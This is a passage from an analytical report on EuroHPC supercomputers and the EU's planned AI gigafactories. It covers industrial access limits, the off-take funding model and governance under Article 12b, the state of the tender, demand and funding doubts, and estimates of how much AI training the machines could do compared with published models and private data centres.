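| All machines, industrial AI track at its ceiling | 70% | 700 petaflops |
| All machines, paid commercial use at its ceiling as well | 50% | 500 petaflops |
| As above, but only what is left for non-AI research if AI for science also reaches its ceiling | 25% | 250 petaflops |

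On these assumptions, research as a whole would have slightly more computing power than before, even if companies used their full allowance. But scientists who don't work on AI could go from 450 petaflops to 250. The first row overstates how much computing power research had before, because companies already used some of the older machines' time.

The hardest period for research would have been the months after April 2025, when EuroHPC had added the industrial routes but had not yet brought the new machines into full use. In January 2026 it still described JUPITER as "soon in production". During that period, companies could have used up to 30% of the Union's computing time through the industrial track, with little new capacity to make up for it. They may have used far less. The ceiling on the older machines works out at about 40 million GPU-hours a year, as much as 13 projects the size of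 MultiSynt would use.

The European Commission's *Progress report on multi-country projects* (2026) puts total funding for AI factories and antennas at €2.6 billion. It predicts a "five-fold increase in AI computing capacity" from the factories' planned machines but gives no baseline. It also understates JUPITER's speed as one billion calculations per second, when the machine is a billion times faster than that.

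The five-fold figure, even if right, describes capacity for AI. EuroHPC must use the new machines primarily for AI development, so they would help climate scientists mainly by drawing companies away from the older ones. The word "temporarily" in the January slides suggests that EuroHPC intends companies to move, but doesn't commit EuroHPC to it. In Finland, companies can't start moving before LUMI-AI arrives in 2027. In Spain, the new capacity will be part of the shared machine, MareNostrum 5. BSC AI Factory's *HPC Access* advertises an AI section that doubles the machine's original capacity, although EuroHPC was still buying that upgrade in January.

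The number of hours EuroHPC awarded to scientific projects on each shared machine, in each round before and after April 2025, would show whether research has lost computing time to companies. Success rates alone would be misleading, because if twice as many groups applied, the rate could halve without any hours moving to companies. Comparing the hours awarded with the hours scientists requested would also show how much demand went unmet.

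These figures are most likely to be in EuroHPC's activity report for 2025 or a study of what academic, public and industrial users need, both of which are in EuroHPC JU's *Publications* for June 2026. If the hours for science on LUMI, Leonardo and MareNostrum 5 fell after April 2025 while awards to companies rose, the opening to industry probably took computing time from research. If the hours for science held steady, the companies' hours must have come from idle time or from other users.

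## How would the AI gigafactories work, and who would use them?

An AI gigafactory would be a mainly private data centre run by an industry-led consortium. The EU and participating states would buy part of its computing time for researchers, public bodies and smaller companies, and the consortium would sell the rest.

No gigafactory exists yet. The tender to choose the consortia is still open, and the EU has committed money only for a first phase, in which the facilities could be well below full size.

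### Who builds a gigafactory, and who pays?

Article 12b of the EuroHPC regulation, which the Council of the European Union added in January 2026, sets out the basic arrangement. A gigafactory must be in an EU member state. Its consortium can be a group of organisations bound by a contract, or a new company they set up for the purpose. The coordinator, the organisation that leads the project, must be headquartered in the EU and controlled by EU owners.

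EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026) allows companies from any OECD country to join a consortium. An American chipmaker or cloud company could therefore be a member, but not the coordinator.

The Council capped the EU's contribution at 17% of the capital cost of the computing infrastructure. One or more participating states must at least match what the EU pays. The consortium pays for the building, the rest of the equipment and all the running costs. Before the tender opened, EuroHPC JU said in answers to common questions that computing infrastructure included processors, memory, storage, networking, racks, software and the cooling and power systems for the racks, but not the building or general site utilities.

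The Council allowed the EU to pay in two ways. It could pay for part of the equipment upfront, and EuroHPC would then own that part for at least five years. Or it could promise to buy computing time of equivalent value. EuroHPC chose the second option for the tender and calls it the "off-take model". Under this model, EuroHPC would own none of the chips, and the consortium has to raise all the money for construction. Public payments start only when the facility is ready to operate, and they continue for five years.

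The promise helps the consortium even before any money arrives. EuroHPC estimates that each gigafactory will need at least €4–5 billion in investment, and a bank is more likely to lend that much if it knows who will rent the machines. A five-year contract with the EU and several governments provides unusually safe income. EuroHPC therefore describes the public authorities as an anchor customer, a large buyer whose early commitment to a facility's capacity makes it possible to finance the facility.

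Independent experts and a financial institution will evaluate the bids, and EuroHPC's governing board will approve the winners. The Commission can block any choice because any majority on the board must include the EU's vote.

### What has the EU promised so far?

EuroHPC has divided the tender into two lots, one for medium-sized gigafactories and one for large ones. Each facility would grow in two phases:

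| | Lot 1 (medium) | Lot 2 (large) |
|---|---|---|
| Number of gigafactories | 4 | 3 |
| Minimum size in Phase 1 | 25,000 H100-equivalents | 40,000 H100-equivalents |
| Minimum size after Phase 2 | 75,000 H100-equivalents | 100,000 H100-equivalents |
| EU money per gigafactory, Phase 1 | Up to €100 million | Up to €200 million |
| Further EU money per gigafactory, Phase 2 | Up to €400 million | Up to €800 million |
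| EU money for the whole lot, Phase 1 | €400 million | €600 million |
| EU money for the whole lot, Phase 2 | Up to €1.6 billion | Up to €2.4 billion |

The states' contributions come on top. Consortia can build as large as they like, but the EU's money stops at these amounts.

Only the €1 billion for Phase 1 is committed, and it comes from the EU budget that ends in 2027. The other €4 billion depends on the 2028–2034 budget, which the EU has not yet adopted, and on the creation of a successor to EuroHPC. In *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’ in a €30bn bid*, Stan (2026) noted the gap between the headline investment and the roughly €1 billion committed.

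The committed funding would not be enough to build a full gigafactory. A Lot 1 facility could finish Phase 1 at about the size of JUPITER, an existing European supercomputer that EuroHPC rates at around 24,000 H100-equivalents. Bidders must submit a binding plan for reaching full size, but EuroHPC makes Phase 2 conditional on EU funds being available. Without money from the next EU budget, the seven facilities would reach full size only if private investors paid for the expansion.

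A consortium has up to 18 months from signing its contract to open Phase 1. One that signed in spring 2027 would have to open by autumn 2028, and the first public payments would run until 2033. Once money for Phase 2 became available, the consortium would have up to 12 months to expand.

The headline figures are difficult to reconcile with the 17% limit. At the launch, the Commission promised up to €10 billion in EU and national funding and expected another €20 billion from private investors, according to the EU's Digital Skills and Jobs Platform (2026). To receive the full EU contribution, a Lot 1 consortium must spend €2.94 billion on computing equipment to get €500 million, and a Lot 2 consortium must spend €5.88 billion to get €1 billion. If all seven gigafactories did so, they would spend €29.4 billion on equipment alone, leaving almost nothing from the €30 billion for buildings, grid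 connections or electricity.

So either private investors put in considerably more than €20 billion, or the public authorities spend less than €10 billion. Lower public spending seems more likely for Lot 2, where the equipment would have to cost more than EuroHPC's minimum estimate for an entire gigafactory.

### How much of a gigafactory would the public money buy?

If the EU pays 17% of the cost of the computing equipment and the states match it, the public share is 34%. Article 12b gives each funder computing time in proportion to its contribution. If the authorities had bought that share of the equipment upfront, they could have expected 34% of the computing time, equivalent to 8,500 of the 25,000 accelerators in a Lot 1 gigafactory in Phase 1.

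Under the off-take model, the public authorities will probably get less, because the hourly price they pay has to cover more than the chips. It also includes electricity, staff, software, user support, the building, interest on the consortium's loans and some profit. The consortium pays these costs for the authorities' hours just as it does for everyone else's.

The size of the effect depends on the price. Over five years, 8,500 accelerators supply about 372 million GPU-hours. The EU and the states would have €200 million to spend on a Lot 1 gigafactory in Phase 1, which would buy all those hours only if the price were €0.54 per hour or less. At the €2 per GPU-hour assumed earlier, they would get 100 million hours, or 9% of the facility's capacity.

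| | Lot 1, Phase 1 | Lot 2, Phase 1 |
|---|---|---|
| EU and state money over five years | €200 million | €400 million |
| Public share at €1 per GPU-hour | 18% | 23% |
| Public share at €2 per GPU-hour | 9% | 11% |
| Public share at €3 per GPU-hour | 6% | 8% |
| Price at which the public share would be 34% | €0.54 | €0.67 |

The figures in the table are calculated for facilities that have the minimum number of accelerators and run them continuously. An hour means one hour on an H100-equivalent. The public percentages would be smaller in a larger facility because the EU's funding does not increase with facility size.

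Several things could raise the share. Newer chips do more work for the same money, so an H100-equivalent hour could cost well under €2 by 2028. Bidders also compete partly on price, and EuroHPC has asked them for the large discounts that long-term customers usually receive. Phase 2 prices, adjusted for the chips' performance, can't be higher than those in the original bid.

In its earlier answers, EuroHPC also planned to add the cost of capital when calculating the value of a purchase commitment. That would compensate for paying later, but not for the electricity and services included in the hourly price. The tender still limits the EU's spending to the fixed amounts in the first table or 17% of the equipment cost, whichever is lower. At any of these prices, commercial customers would have at least two-thirds of the computing time, and quite possibly nine-tenths.

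### What would the public authorities do with their time?

EuroHPC is buying a set of services along with the computing time, and it sorts them into three layers:

- Layer 1 gives expert users direct access to the accelerators, on which they run their own software.
- Layer 2 adds ready-made tools for training, fine-tuning and running models. EuroHPC expects scientists and AI developers to use it most.
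- Layer 3 provides finished models for tasks such as translating or analysing documents. It is meant for public administrations and smaller firms without AI specialists.

A university group training its own model would probably use Layer 2, and a town council translating its forms would use Layer 3. In the first contracts, public authorities will split their time equally between Layers 2 and 3 in Lot 1, and will put 60% into Layer 2 and 40% into Layer 3 in Lot 2. EuroHPC can adjust the split by up to 10% at first and more freely in later contracts. Groups that want only Layer 1 can get it from the Layer 2 time, but the authorities still pay the Layer 2 price.

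The Union's computing time will be free for much the same users as at an AI factory, plus scale-ups. Larger firms would presumably rent time directly from the consortium.

Article 12b sets no percentage limit on companies' use of the Union's computing time, whereas paid commercial use of EuroHPC's own machines can't exceed 20% of the Union's time on them. Instead, EuroHPC's governing board must monitor who uses the gigafactories' time and correct any "significant imbalance" between types of user, relative to demand. The board must also reserve some computing resources for EU-funded research and innovation projects, with priority in scheduling. This is the closest Article 12b comes to a guarantee for science, but the Council did not fix an amount, and companies also take part in many EU-funded projects.

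The gigafactories may also provide free computing time for open frontier models, and member states can add some of their own. At €2 per GPU-hour, the EU's firm €1 billion would buy 100 million GPU-hours a year across all seven facilities, about eight times the maximum award to the EUROPA consortium, which won the Frontier AI Grand Challenge. Only a little over half of that time would be in the layers suitable for training, and other users would need some of it.

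Training a large model also takes thousands of accelerators at once. At €2 per GPU-hour, the public share of a Lot 1 gigafactory in Phase 1 would average about 2,280 accelerators. A project could use far more for a few weeks if other public users waited and the consortium agreed to free up the machines. EuroHPC requires consortia to do this only on a "best-efforts basis", so a paying customer's work could delay a public training run.

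### Could Amazon, Microsoft or Google use a gigafactory?

Hyperscalers, the largest cloud companies, could be among a gigafactory's biggest users. EuroHPC explicitly allows them to act as anchor customers. A hyperscaler could rent a section of the gigafactory for several years and sell services from it to its own clients. It may keep "operational autonomy" over that section.

In the core of a gigafactory, operational data must stay in the EU, staff must run critical services from within the EU, and the whole operation must be under the jurisdiction of a member state. By the fourth year of operation, the consortium should also be using European-controlled cloud and AI software. EuroHPC does not necessarily apply these conditions to the services that hyperscalers sell from their own sections, so one part of the building could work much like an American cloud company's data centre.

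In *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU's AI Gigafactories* (2026), the think tank Open Future sees a contradiction here, because the companies with enough demand to make a gigafactory viable probably include those the EU wants to depend on less. Citing a Commission impact assessment, it adds that Amazon, Microsoft and Google often lease new data-centre space in Europe, largely because contracts with them give the operators a quicker return.

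User screening applies throughout the facility, including in a hyperscaler's section. Each consortium must describe how it will check requests for access, and EuroHPC extended this duty to any capacity that an anchor customer manages or resells, whatever the commercial arrangement. A hyperscaler could therefore keep control of its own services, but it would have to let the consortium screen its customers or screen them on the consortium's behalf.

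It is hard to predict how thorough the checks would be, because EuroHPC lets bidders choose the method and scores what they propose. A cloud company may have thousands of clients who sign up online, and checking their names and countries is far easier than finding out what each one is computing.

Each gigafactory must also have a public governance body, made up of the Commission and the states that fund it. The consortium manages the business but needs the body's approval in advance for three kinds of decision:

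- access agreements with entities from outside the EU that might raise concerns about the EU's security, autonomy or strategic interests
- major changes to the facility's ownership, control or finances, or moving critical assets out of the EU
- a significant change in the facility's strategic purpose.

In the tender, EuroHPC also tasked the body with regularly monitoring what types of users the facility has and how it screens them. The body can suggest further measures if the screening looks weak.

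These checks are mostly about security and foreign influence. An American company training a commercial model might need approval, but a French company training a similar model probably wouldn't. Article 12b doesn't require the public governance body to ask whether a user's work is scientific. Its monitoring could show how many users are universities and how many are companies, but that wouldn't reliably show how much of the work is scientific, because a university can do contract work for a company and a company can do basic research.

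### Can an AI factory become a gigafactory?

Under a separate paragraph of Article 12b, a selected AI factory may "substantially scale up", and the EU money it has already received then counts towards the 17%. The same applies to the states' money. A consortium pays for the additional investment and for running the enlarged facility. The centre that already hosts the machine can act as coordinator.

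Suppose an AI factory has €400 million of computing equipment and the EU paid for half of it. A consortium then expands the site until the equipment is worth €3 billion. The EU can contribute up to 17% of that, or €510 million, so it could add up to €310 million to the €200 million it has already paid. Its share of the computing time would fall from 50% to about 17%, but that smaller share would represent about two and a half times as much equipment as before.

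JUPITER, at about 24,000 H100-equivalents, would have to roughly triple in size to reach the minimum for a gigafactory. Researchers might gain computing time from such an expansion, but a supercomputing centre whose machine was entirely publicly funded would then be part of a facility that mainly serves paying customers.

### Where does the tender stand?

Commission president Ursula von der Leyen proposed four or five gigafactories in February 2025. The Commission then informally asked for expressions of interest in building one, which did not commit anyone to bid. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technological sovereignty, said the response was 77 projects for 60 sites, according to ECO's *Comissária europeia espera ver as primeiras gigafábricas de IA* (2026). Techzine's *EU’s €20B AI gigafactory plan faces growing backlash* gives the figure as 76.

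The formal process has been slow. At one point the Commission aimed to choose the winners by the end of 2025, but the tender did not open until 30 July 2026. The deadlines have since moved several times:

| Date | Deadline for Lot 1 | Deadline for Lot 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 30 July 2026, at the launch | 12 November 2026 | 12 November 2026 |
| By 22 October 2026 | 3 December 2026 | 3 December 2026 |
| 5 November 2026 | 4 February 2027 | 3 December 2026 |
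| Later report, not confirmed by EuroHPC's call page on 20 November | 4 February 2027 | 30 December 2026 |

The first extension came after EuroHPC had received no bids, according to Economía Digital's *Europa amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA* (2026). That was three weeks before the original deadline, and companies often submit large bids at the last minute, so the absence of bids was weak evidence that they lacked interest.

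EuroHPC JU extended Lot 1 again on 5 November to give member states time to complete their budget procedures and commit money. For technical reasons, bidders also had to resubmit anything already entered in the system. The Spanish legal news site El Derecho reported that EuroHPC moved Lot 2 to 30 December to give bidders more time to prepare.

A few bidders have gone public:

- Spain's consortium is after a Lot 2 gigafactory. El Derecho lists its members as the Spanish and Catalan governments, Banco Santander, the construction company ACS, Telefónica and the AI company Multiverse Computing. Portugal has been negotiating a joint bid with Spain.
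- Nokia, Telia, Verda, Nscale and Skeleton have joined forces for a Nordic-Baltic bid, as Stan (2026), in *Five firms team up to bid for a Nordic-Baltic AI gigafactory*, reported on 16 November.
- České Radiokomunikace, a Czech telecoms infrastructure company, wants to build near Prague. According to e15's *Česko má šanci na technologickou investici za desítky miliard*, its data centre there is already under construction and will open even if the bid fails.

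ERA Portal Austria (2026) reported at the launch that awards were due by early 2027. El Derecho still gave that date after the Lot 2 extension, but it looks hard to meet for Lot 1, where bidding doesn't close until February. Virkkunen told reporters in Lisbon on 9 November that she hoped EuroHPC could choose the winners and start the projects within a year. The facilities would take longer to open.

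### Are there enough customers?

In May 2025, before the tender existed, the German AI Association warned that consortia might invest heavily in gigafactories and then find too few paying customers, Science|Business reported. The association wanted the Commission to start with two gigafactories and a higher share of public funding.

Data-centre businesses usually rely on a single AI company that needs enough computing power to fill the building. The Bertelsmann Stiftung, a German foundation, considers this less feasible in Europe. It recommends serving many smaller clients, who would need help with software and training as well as computing time. EuroHPC's three layers of service partly meet these needs, but smaller clients are more expensive to find and support.

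Experts at a roundtable in Amsterdam in March 2026 raised the same doubt. According to *The AI Gigafactory*, an essay about the discussion, none of them saw a clearly justified business case. Companies that might build a gigafactory have been cautious too. Before the tender opened, Deutsche Telekom's chief executive said the company would take part only if industry and government customers guaranteed demand, as reported in The Next Web's *The EU’s €20 billion plan for five AI gigafactories is falling apart*. Telefónica was considering a stake of only 10–15% in a joint venture. The Schwarz Group, which owns Lidl, had become less enthusiastic and was building a data centre near Berlin without EU money.

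The most recent criticism is in Fakti's *Construction of artificial intelligence factories at a standstill*, which relays interviews by another news site. Three participants in the application process described growing scepticism, and industry experts said that very few companies want to rent computing power to train their own models. The experts estimated that about 30% of current demand is for training and 70% for using finished models, and objected that gigafactories would have to divide their capacity equally between the two.

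That last objection seems to be a misunderstanding. The tender's 50/50 split is between Layer 2 and Layer 3 services, and Layer 2 can include running models as well as training them. The split applies only to the time that public authorities buy in Lot 1, so a consortium could sell the rest of its capacity in whatever proportion its customers wanted.

Virkkunen has responded to the doubts by saying that the Commission had expected four or five interested participants and got 77 projects. This is good evidence that companies and regions would like a subsidised gigafactory, but little evidence about whether anyone would rent time in one. EuroHPC has also been turning down applications for its existing supercomputers, which shows unmet demand. But SMEs and researchers use those machines for free, and some of them would not pay market prices.

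The global cloud companies are a more convincing source of demand. The Decoder puts the planned spending of big US technology companies at about 20 times the €30 billion for gigafactories. If one of them rented a large section, a gigafactory could be full even if few European companies ever trained a model there. Gigafactories therefore seem more likely to depend heavily on American customers than to stand empty. To limit that dependence, EuroHPC asks bidders how they will handle the risk of having only a few large customers and how they will attract more European ones over time.

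### Is there enough money?

Fakti's sources also worried, with more reason, about funding. They said that public money would cover only the AI chips. Networking, storage and software are also eligible, but the sources were right that the consortium has to pay for the building and electricity. If a gigafactory needed €3 billion of computing equipment and another €1 billion for everything else, a 34% contribution to the equipment would be about €1 billion, or a quarter of the construction cost. Including five years of electricity bills would lower that share further.

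Phase 2 is the bigger risk, because consortia must plan for it without knowing whether the EU will pay. Even the Phase 1 money depends on the states, which must match the EU's contribution. Each state that wants a gigafactory must make a binding commitment, but it pays only if EuroHPC selects a site on its territory.

Virkkunen called the delay "very regrettable" but attributed it to the scale of the projects and to requests from member states that needed to arrange financing and contracts. In Diário de Notícias' *Comissão "lamenta" atraso nas "gigafábricas" de IA, mas entende*, she linked the delay to the decision to include smaller gigafactories, because some countries that want one still need their parliaments to approve the money. She also said the larger projects were on track for 3 December. If El Derecho is right about the new date, bidders for the larger projects needed more time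 as well.

The bids should provide better evidence of funding and demand. Consortia have to show their own investment commitments and can support their case with letters of intent or signed contracts from future customers, according to Open Future. The shares of those contracts held by hyperscalers, European companies and research organisations would be the first real indication of who will use the gigafactories.

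## How much AI training could these machines do?

JUPITER, Europe's largest working public supercomputer, could repeat the training of GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, in under a month if one project had the whole machine. A typical EuroHPC grant gives a company far less computing time, enough to train a small language model or fine-tune a larger one. Private developers have also moved far beyond GPT-4, and the largest private data centre has roughly 60 times JUPITER's power supply.

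### Why can the same machine run climate models and language models?

A climate model divides the atmosphere into millions of boxes and calculates, step by step, how air, heat and moisture move between them. Climate modelling and AI training both consist largely of calculations that accelerators can do thousands at a time, and both need fast connections between chips. IT-Online reported that Jülich researchers and Nvidia used JUPITER to simulate a 50-qubit quantum computer. The simulation ran on the same chips that Domyn uses for AI.

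Simulations usually need more precise numbers than AI training does. They traditionally use 64-bit numbers, which have about 16 significant digits, because small rounding errors can build up over millions of steps. AI training mostly uses 16-bit numbers, with two to four digits, and increasingly 8-bit ones. Chips can do many more calculations per second with shorter numbers. Some science can use shorter numbers too, and several weather services now run their forecasts in 32-bit arithmetic.

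Chipmakers have recently sped up low-precision arithmetic much more than 64-bit arithmetic. LUMI-AI, the Finnish machine due in 2027, should have ten times the AI capacity of the current LUMI but slightly less than twice its capacity for traditional scientific computing, according to LUMI. Scientists still benefit from the new machine, and AMD, which makes its chips, advertises it for high-precision work as well as AI.

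Scientists could gain much less from the upgrade to Spain's MareNostrum 5, which includes Nvidia's GB300 chips. Nvidia's specifications list about 67 trillion 64-bit operations per second for an H100, 40 trillion for a GB200 and just over 1 trillion for a GB300. A simulation that needs 64-bit precision would run far better on the H100s that MareNostrum 5 already has.

The gigafactories could go further in this direction. The formula for scoring chips in EuroHPC JU's *Tender Specifications* (2026) gives 60% of the weight to 8-bit and 4-bit arithmetic and none to 64-bit arithmetic. A bidder would lose no points under this formula by choosing chips that are almost useless for precise simulation.

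Short numbers also explain some of the very high speeds in press releases. EuroHPC JU (2025) gave Leonardo's speed as 241.2 petaflops, which is a 64-bit result. For IT4LIA, the new AI system on the same site in Bologna, EuroHPC JU (2026) promised more than 160 exaflops, which is a peak speed for running finished models, apparently with 4-bit numbers. That figure is about 660 times Leonardo's, but in 16-bit arithmetic IT4LIA would be about five times as fast as Leonardo.

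### How big are the machines?

The tender's formula also converts chips into H100-equivalents. For each number format, it combines the chip's calculating speed (C) with a measure of how fast the chip can fetch data from memory (M), as 1 / (1/M + 1/C), so the slower of the two limits the result. EuroHPC weights the results, adds them up and divides by the H100's total. A GB200 in Nvidia's NVL72 configuration counts as 3.44 H100s.

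That score overstates how good new chips are for training. Applying the formula to Nvidia's specifications shows that one point of the 3.44 comes from 4-bit arithmetic, for which the H100 scores zero. Developers use 4-bit numbers mainly to run finished models. In 16-bit arithmetic, a GB200 does about 2.5 times as much as an H100. The table gives both conversions.

| Machine | Accelerators | H100-equivalents, tender score | H100-equivalents, 16-bit | Estimated power | In service |
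|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight older systems, including LUMI, Leonardo and MareNostrum 5 | 30,324 Nvidia A100, H100 and H200, AMD MI250X | Not calculated | About 13,000 | Not calculated | From 2021 |
| JUPITER (Germany) | About 24,000 Nvidia GH200 | 24,000 | 24,000 | 14 MW | 2026 |
| Arrhenius (Sweden) | 1,528 Nvidia GH200 | 1,500 | 1,500 | 1 MW | Inaugurated September 2026 |
| DAEDALUS (Greece) | 1,000–2,000 Nvidia GH200 | 1,000–2,000 | 1,000–2,000 | 1 MW | Inaugurated October 2026 |
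| MareNostrum 5 upgrade (Spain) | About 2,000 Nvidia GB200 and GB300 | 7,000–9,000 | 5,000 | 4–5 MW | Installation from early 2026 |
| IT4LIA (Italy) | Over 8,000 Nvidia GB200 | 27,500 | 20,000 | 17 MW | Originally due by end of 2026 |
| MeluXina-AI (Luxembourg) | 1,008 Nvidia GB200 | 3,500 | 2,500 | 2 MW | Installation from autumn 2026 |
| HammerHAI (Germany) | Over 850 Nvidia GB200 | 2,900 | 2,100 | 2 MW | Expected second half of 2026 |
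| Mimer (Sweden) | 400 Nvidia GB200 | 1,400 | 1,000 | 1 MW | Installation from 2026 |
| LUMI-AI (Finland) | AMD MI430X, number not published | Unknown | Possibly 40,000 | Unknown | Second half of 2027 |

The chip counts for IT4LIA, HammerHAI and Mimer come from a June announcement by NVIDIA (2026), which claims to supply over 90% of Europe's AI factory build-out. The count for Arrhenius comes from NAISS (2026), Sweden's national supercomputing organisation, and the count for MeluXina-AI from EuroHPC JU (2026). EuroHPC JU listed 27,104 GH200 chips for three machines together, and DAEDALUS has roughly what remains after subtracting the other two.

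Other entries are rougher. EuroHPC JU's *Contract Signed to Boost MareNostrum 5’s AI Capabilities* (2026) doesn't give a chip count, so the upgrade's figure is estimated from its advertised speed. The power column uses the tender's lower estimate of 15 MW for 25,000 H100-equivalents, which suits recent chips. The figure for LUMI-AI is LUMI's 16-bit capacity multiplied by ten. If the promised tenfold increase compares 8-bit speed on the new machine with 16-bit speed on the old one, the true figure would be at most half as large.

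IT4LIA will overtake JUPITER by the tender's score when it opens, but it will have slightly less computing power in 16-bit arithmetic. It has grown since the planning stage, when slides from an ECMWF workshop gave a target of more than 50 exaflops in 8-bit arithmetic. Nvidia now quotes 82 exaflops for training. The same slides put LISA, the recent upgrade to Leonardo, at 5 exaflops, or about 1,300 H100s. EuroHPC JU expects the Bologna site to have over 20,000 accelerators in total, but more than half will be Leonardo's older chips.

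With LISA added to the table, but without LUMI-AI and France's Alice Recoque, the EuroHPC total is about 72,000 H100-equivalents in 16-bit arithmetic, or 85,000 by the tender's score. That capacity, spread over more than a dozen machines, is roughly the minimum for one medium-sized gigafactory.

Spreading the money over many sites buys fewer accelerators. IT4LIA's €290 million contract works out at about €36,000 per accelerator, compared with €65,000 for HammerHAI, €79,000 for MeluXina-AI and €74,000 for Mimer, which cost €29.76 million (EuroHPC JU, 2026). These prices also cover storage, installation and maintenance. But at IT4LIA's rate, the money for the three smaller systems would have bought about 4,500 accelerators instead of 2,258.

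### How much training does a grant buy?

An H100 can do at most about 10^15 16-bit floating-point operations (FLOP) per second. Real training runs achieve only a share of this, called utilisation, because chips wait for data and for each other. Meta reported 38–43% utilisation for Llama 3.1 405B, its largest model of 2024, so 40% is a reasonable assumption for a well-run project. At 40% utilisation, an H100 does 4×10^14 useful FLOP per second, or 1.44×10^18 per hour.

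A full Fast Lane grant of 50,000 GPU-hours therefore comes to about 7×10^22 FLOP. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six FLOP per parameter for each token (a word or piece of a word) in the training text, so the grant could train a model with 7 billion parameters on 1.7 trillion tokens. Meta's Llama 2 7B, a small model from 2023, was trained on 2 trillion.

The same 50,000 hours provide much less computing on an older machine. In 16-bit arithmetic, an A100 is about a third as fast as an H100, and an MI250X is about 40% as fast. The table applies these ratios to the awards described earlier.

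| Computing time | H100-equivalent hours | Training FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Full Fast Lane grant on A100s | 16,000 | 2×10^22 |
| Full Fast Lane grant on H100s | 50,000 | 7×10^22 |
| Each Large AI Grand Challenge winner, if split equally | 700,000 | 1×10^24 |
| Most that one company could use on MareNostrum 5 in a year | 4.07 million | 6×10^24 |
| EUROPA consortium, at most | 8.9 million | 1.3×10^25 |

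The computing time in the fourth row would be enough to train a serious general-purpose model. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported training DeepSeek-V3, which rivalled leading American models when it came out in December 2024, with 2.8 million GPU-hours. It used H800s, an export version of the H100 with the same 16-bit speed. The figure excludes experiments before the final training, and few teams could match DeepSeek's efficiency. Still, the computing time for such a model would fit within the largest allocation a company could request on MareNostrum 5.

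If the EUROPA consortium's model uses all of its 400 billion or more parameters for every token, 1.3×10^25 FLOP would be enough to train it on about 5 trillion tokens. That is less than the minimum of 20 tokens per parameter that researchers often recommend, which would be 8 trillion here, and Meta used more than 15 trillion for a model of about this size. The consortium could train on more tokens with the same compute by using a "mixture of experts", a design in which each token passes through only part of the model. DeepSeek-V3 works this way, using 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token.

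### What could a whole machine do?

At 40% utilisation, all of JUPITER would do about 8.3×10^23 FLOP a day, reaching 10^25 in 12 days and 7.5×10^25 in 90. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses systemic risk, which gives its developer extra duties.

Twelve days is the best case, because a company on the industrial AI track would compete with others for at most about 15% of the machine, if the ceiling applies to each machine separately. A less experienced team might also get well under 40% utilisation.

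| Share of JUPITER | Measure | 20% utilisation | 30% utilisation | 40% utilisation | 50% utilisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | FLOP in 90 days | 3.7×10^25 | 5.6×10^25 | 7.5×10^25 | 9.3×10^25 |
| All | Days to 10^25 | 24 | 16 | 12 | 10 |
| Half (the Union's maximum share) | FLOP in 90 days | 1.9×10^25 | 2.8×10^25 | 3.7×10^25 | 4.7×10^25 |
| Half (the Union's maximum share) | Days to 10^25 | 48 | 32 | 24 | 19 |
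| 15% (industrial AI track at its ceiling) | FLOP in 90 days | 5.6×10^24 | 8.4×10^24 | 1.1×10^25 | 1.4×10^25 |
| 15% (industrial AI track at its ceiling) | Days to 10^25 | 161 | 107 | 80 | 64 |

Even the entire industrial share, given to one company, would take between two and five months to reach the AI Act's threshold.

A gigafactory of 100,000 H100-equivalents would do about 3×10^26 FLOP in 90 days at 40% utilisation. If the consortium reached that size with GB200s and trained in 16-bit arithmetic, the figure would fall to about 2.3×10^26, because the tender's score also counts those chips' performance in other number formats.

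The next table compares JUPITER and a gigafactory of that size with published figures for some well-known models. OpenAI and Meta published the figures for GPT-3 and Llama. The DeepSeek-V3 figure is calculated from the model's published size and amount of training data. The figures for GPT-4 and Grok 4 are estimates by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI computing, and are less certain.

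| Model | Training FLOP | All of JUPITER | 100,000 H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (2020) | 3×10^23 | 9 hours | 2 hours |
| DeepSeek-V3 (2024) | 3×10^24 | 4 days | 1 day |
| GPT-4 (2023) | 2×10^25 | 25 days | 6 days |
| Llama 3.1 405B (2024) | 4×10^25 | 46 days | 11 days |
| Grok 4 (2025) | 5×10^26 | 20 months | 5 months |

The leading AI companies don't publish how much computing they used to train their closed 2026 models, so the table stops in 2025. The newest models could have used considerably more than Grok 4.

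### How do they compare with private data centres?

In September 2026, Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* ranked Colossus 2, built by Elon Musk's company xAI, first among operating sites, at about 946 MW. EuroHPC requires a full-size gigafactory to supply its computing equipment with at least 120 MW in Lot 1 and 150 MW in Lot 2. If all seven planned gigafactories, four in Lot 1 and three in Lot 2, were built at the minimum full size, they would have 930 MW in total, about as much as Colossus 2 alone. The comparison is approximate because Epoch AI and EuroHPC may count cooling and other overheads differently.

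Colossus 2 would have about 1.6 million H100-equivalents if it fitted as many into each megawatt as the tender's lower estimate suggests. It could then match JUPITER's 90 days of training in less than a day and a half, but a company would probably divide such a site among several models and customers.

Gigafactories could also be larger than the minimum. If 25,000 H100-equivalents need 15 MW, 150 MW would support 250,000, and EuroHPC gives Lot 2 bidders extra points for up to 200,000. A facility with 200,000 could do about 6×10^26 FLOP in 90 days, more than Epoch AI's estimate of the compute used to train Grok 4. But public users would have less than half of that capacity.

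### Are AI factories limited to "middle-range" models?

The Council of the European Union expected AI factories mainly to develop "middle-range" models, but didn't define the term. If it meant models well below the frontier, the calculations support its expectation. Ninety days on all of JUPITER would provide only about 15% of the estimated computing used to train Grok 4, which is more than a year old. If it meant models below the AI Act's 10^25 threshold, both JUPITER and IT4LIA are powerful enough to train larger ones.

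Most of the other new AI systems are much smaller. If the whole machine were used to train one model, HammerHAI would need about four and a half months to reach 10^25 FLOP, and Mimer would need more than nine. EuroHPC JU (2026) described HammerHAI as suited to "medium- to large-scale AI workloads", which is fair for fine-tuning and research but generous for training general-purpose models from scratch.

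The boundary between a factory and a gigafactory also shifts with each generation of chips. Agence Europe's *European Commission launches call for tenders to create several AI Gigafactories* gave the minimum for a full-size gigafactory as 75,000 high-performance processors. But the tender counts in H100-equivalents, so about 22,000 GB200s would be enough. Nvidia's newer Vera Rubin chips count as 7.26 H100s each, so a consortium would need only about 10,300 of them, not many more than the 8,000 accelerators in IT4LIA. An AI factory with 25,000 GB200s, about as many processors as EuroHPC expects in its largest factories, would already be large enough to count as a gigafactory.

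The Council was broadly right about the machines EuroHPC has and is buying now, but most companies are limited more by the size of their grant than by the size of the machine.

### What do the sums leave out?

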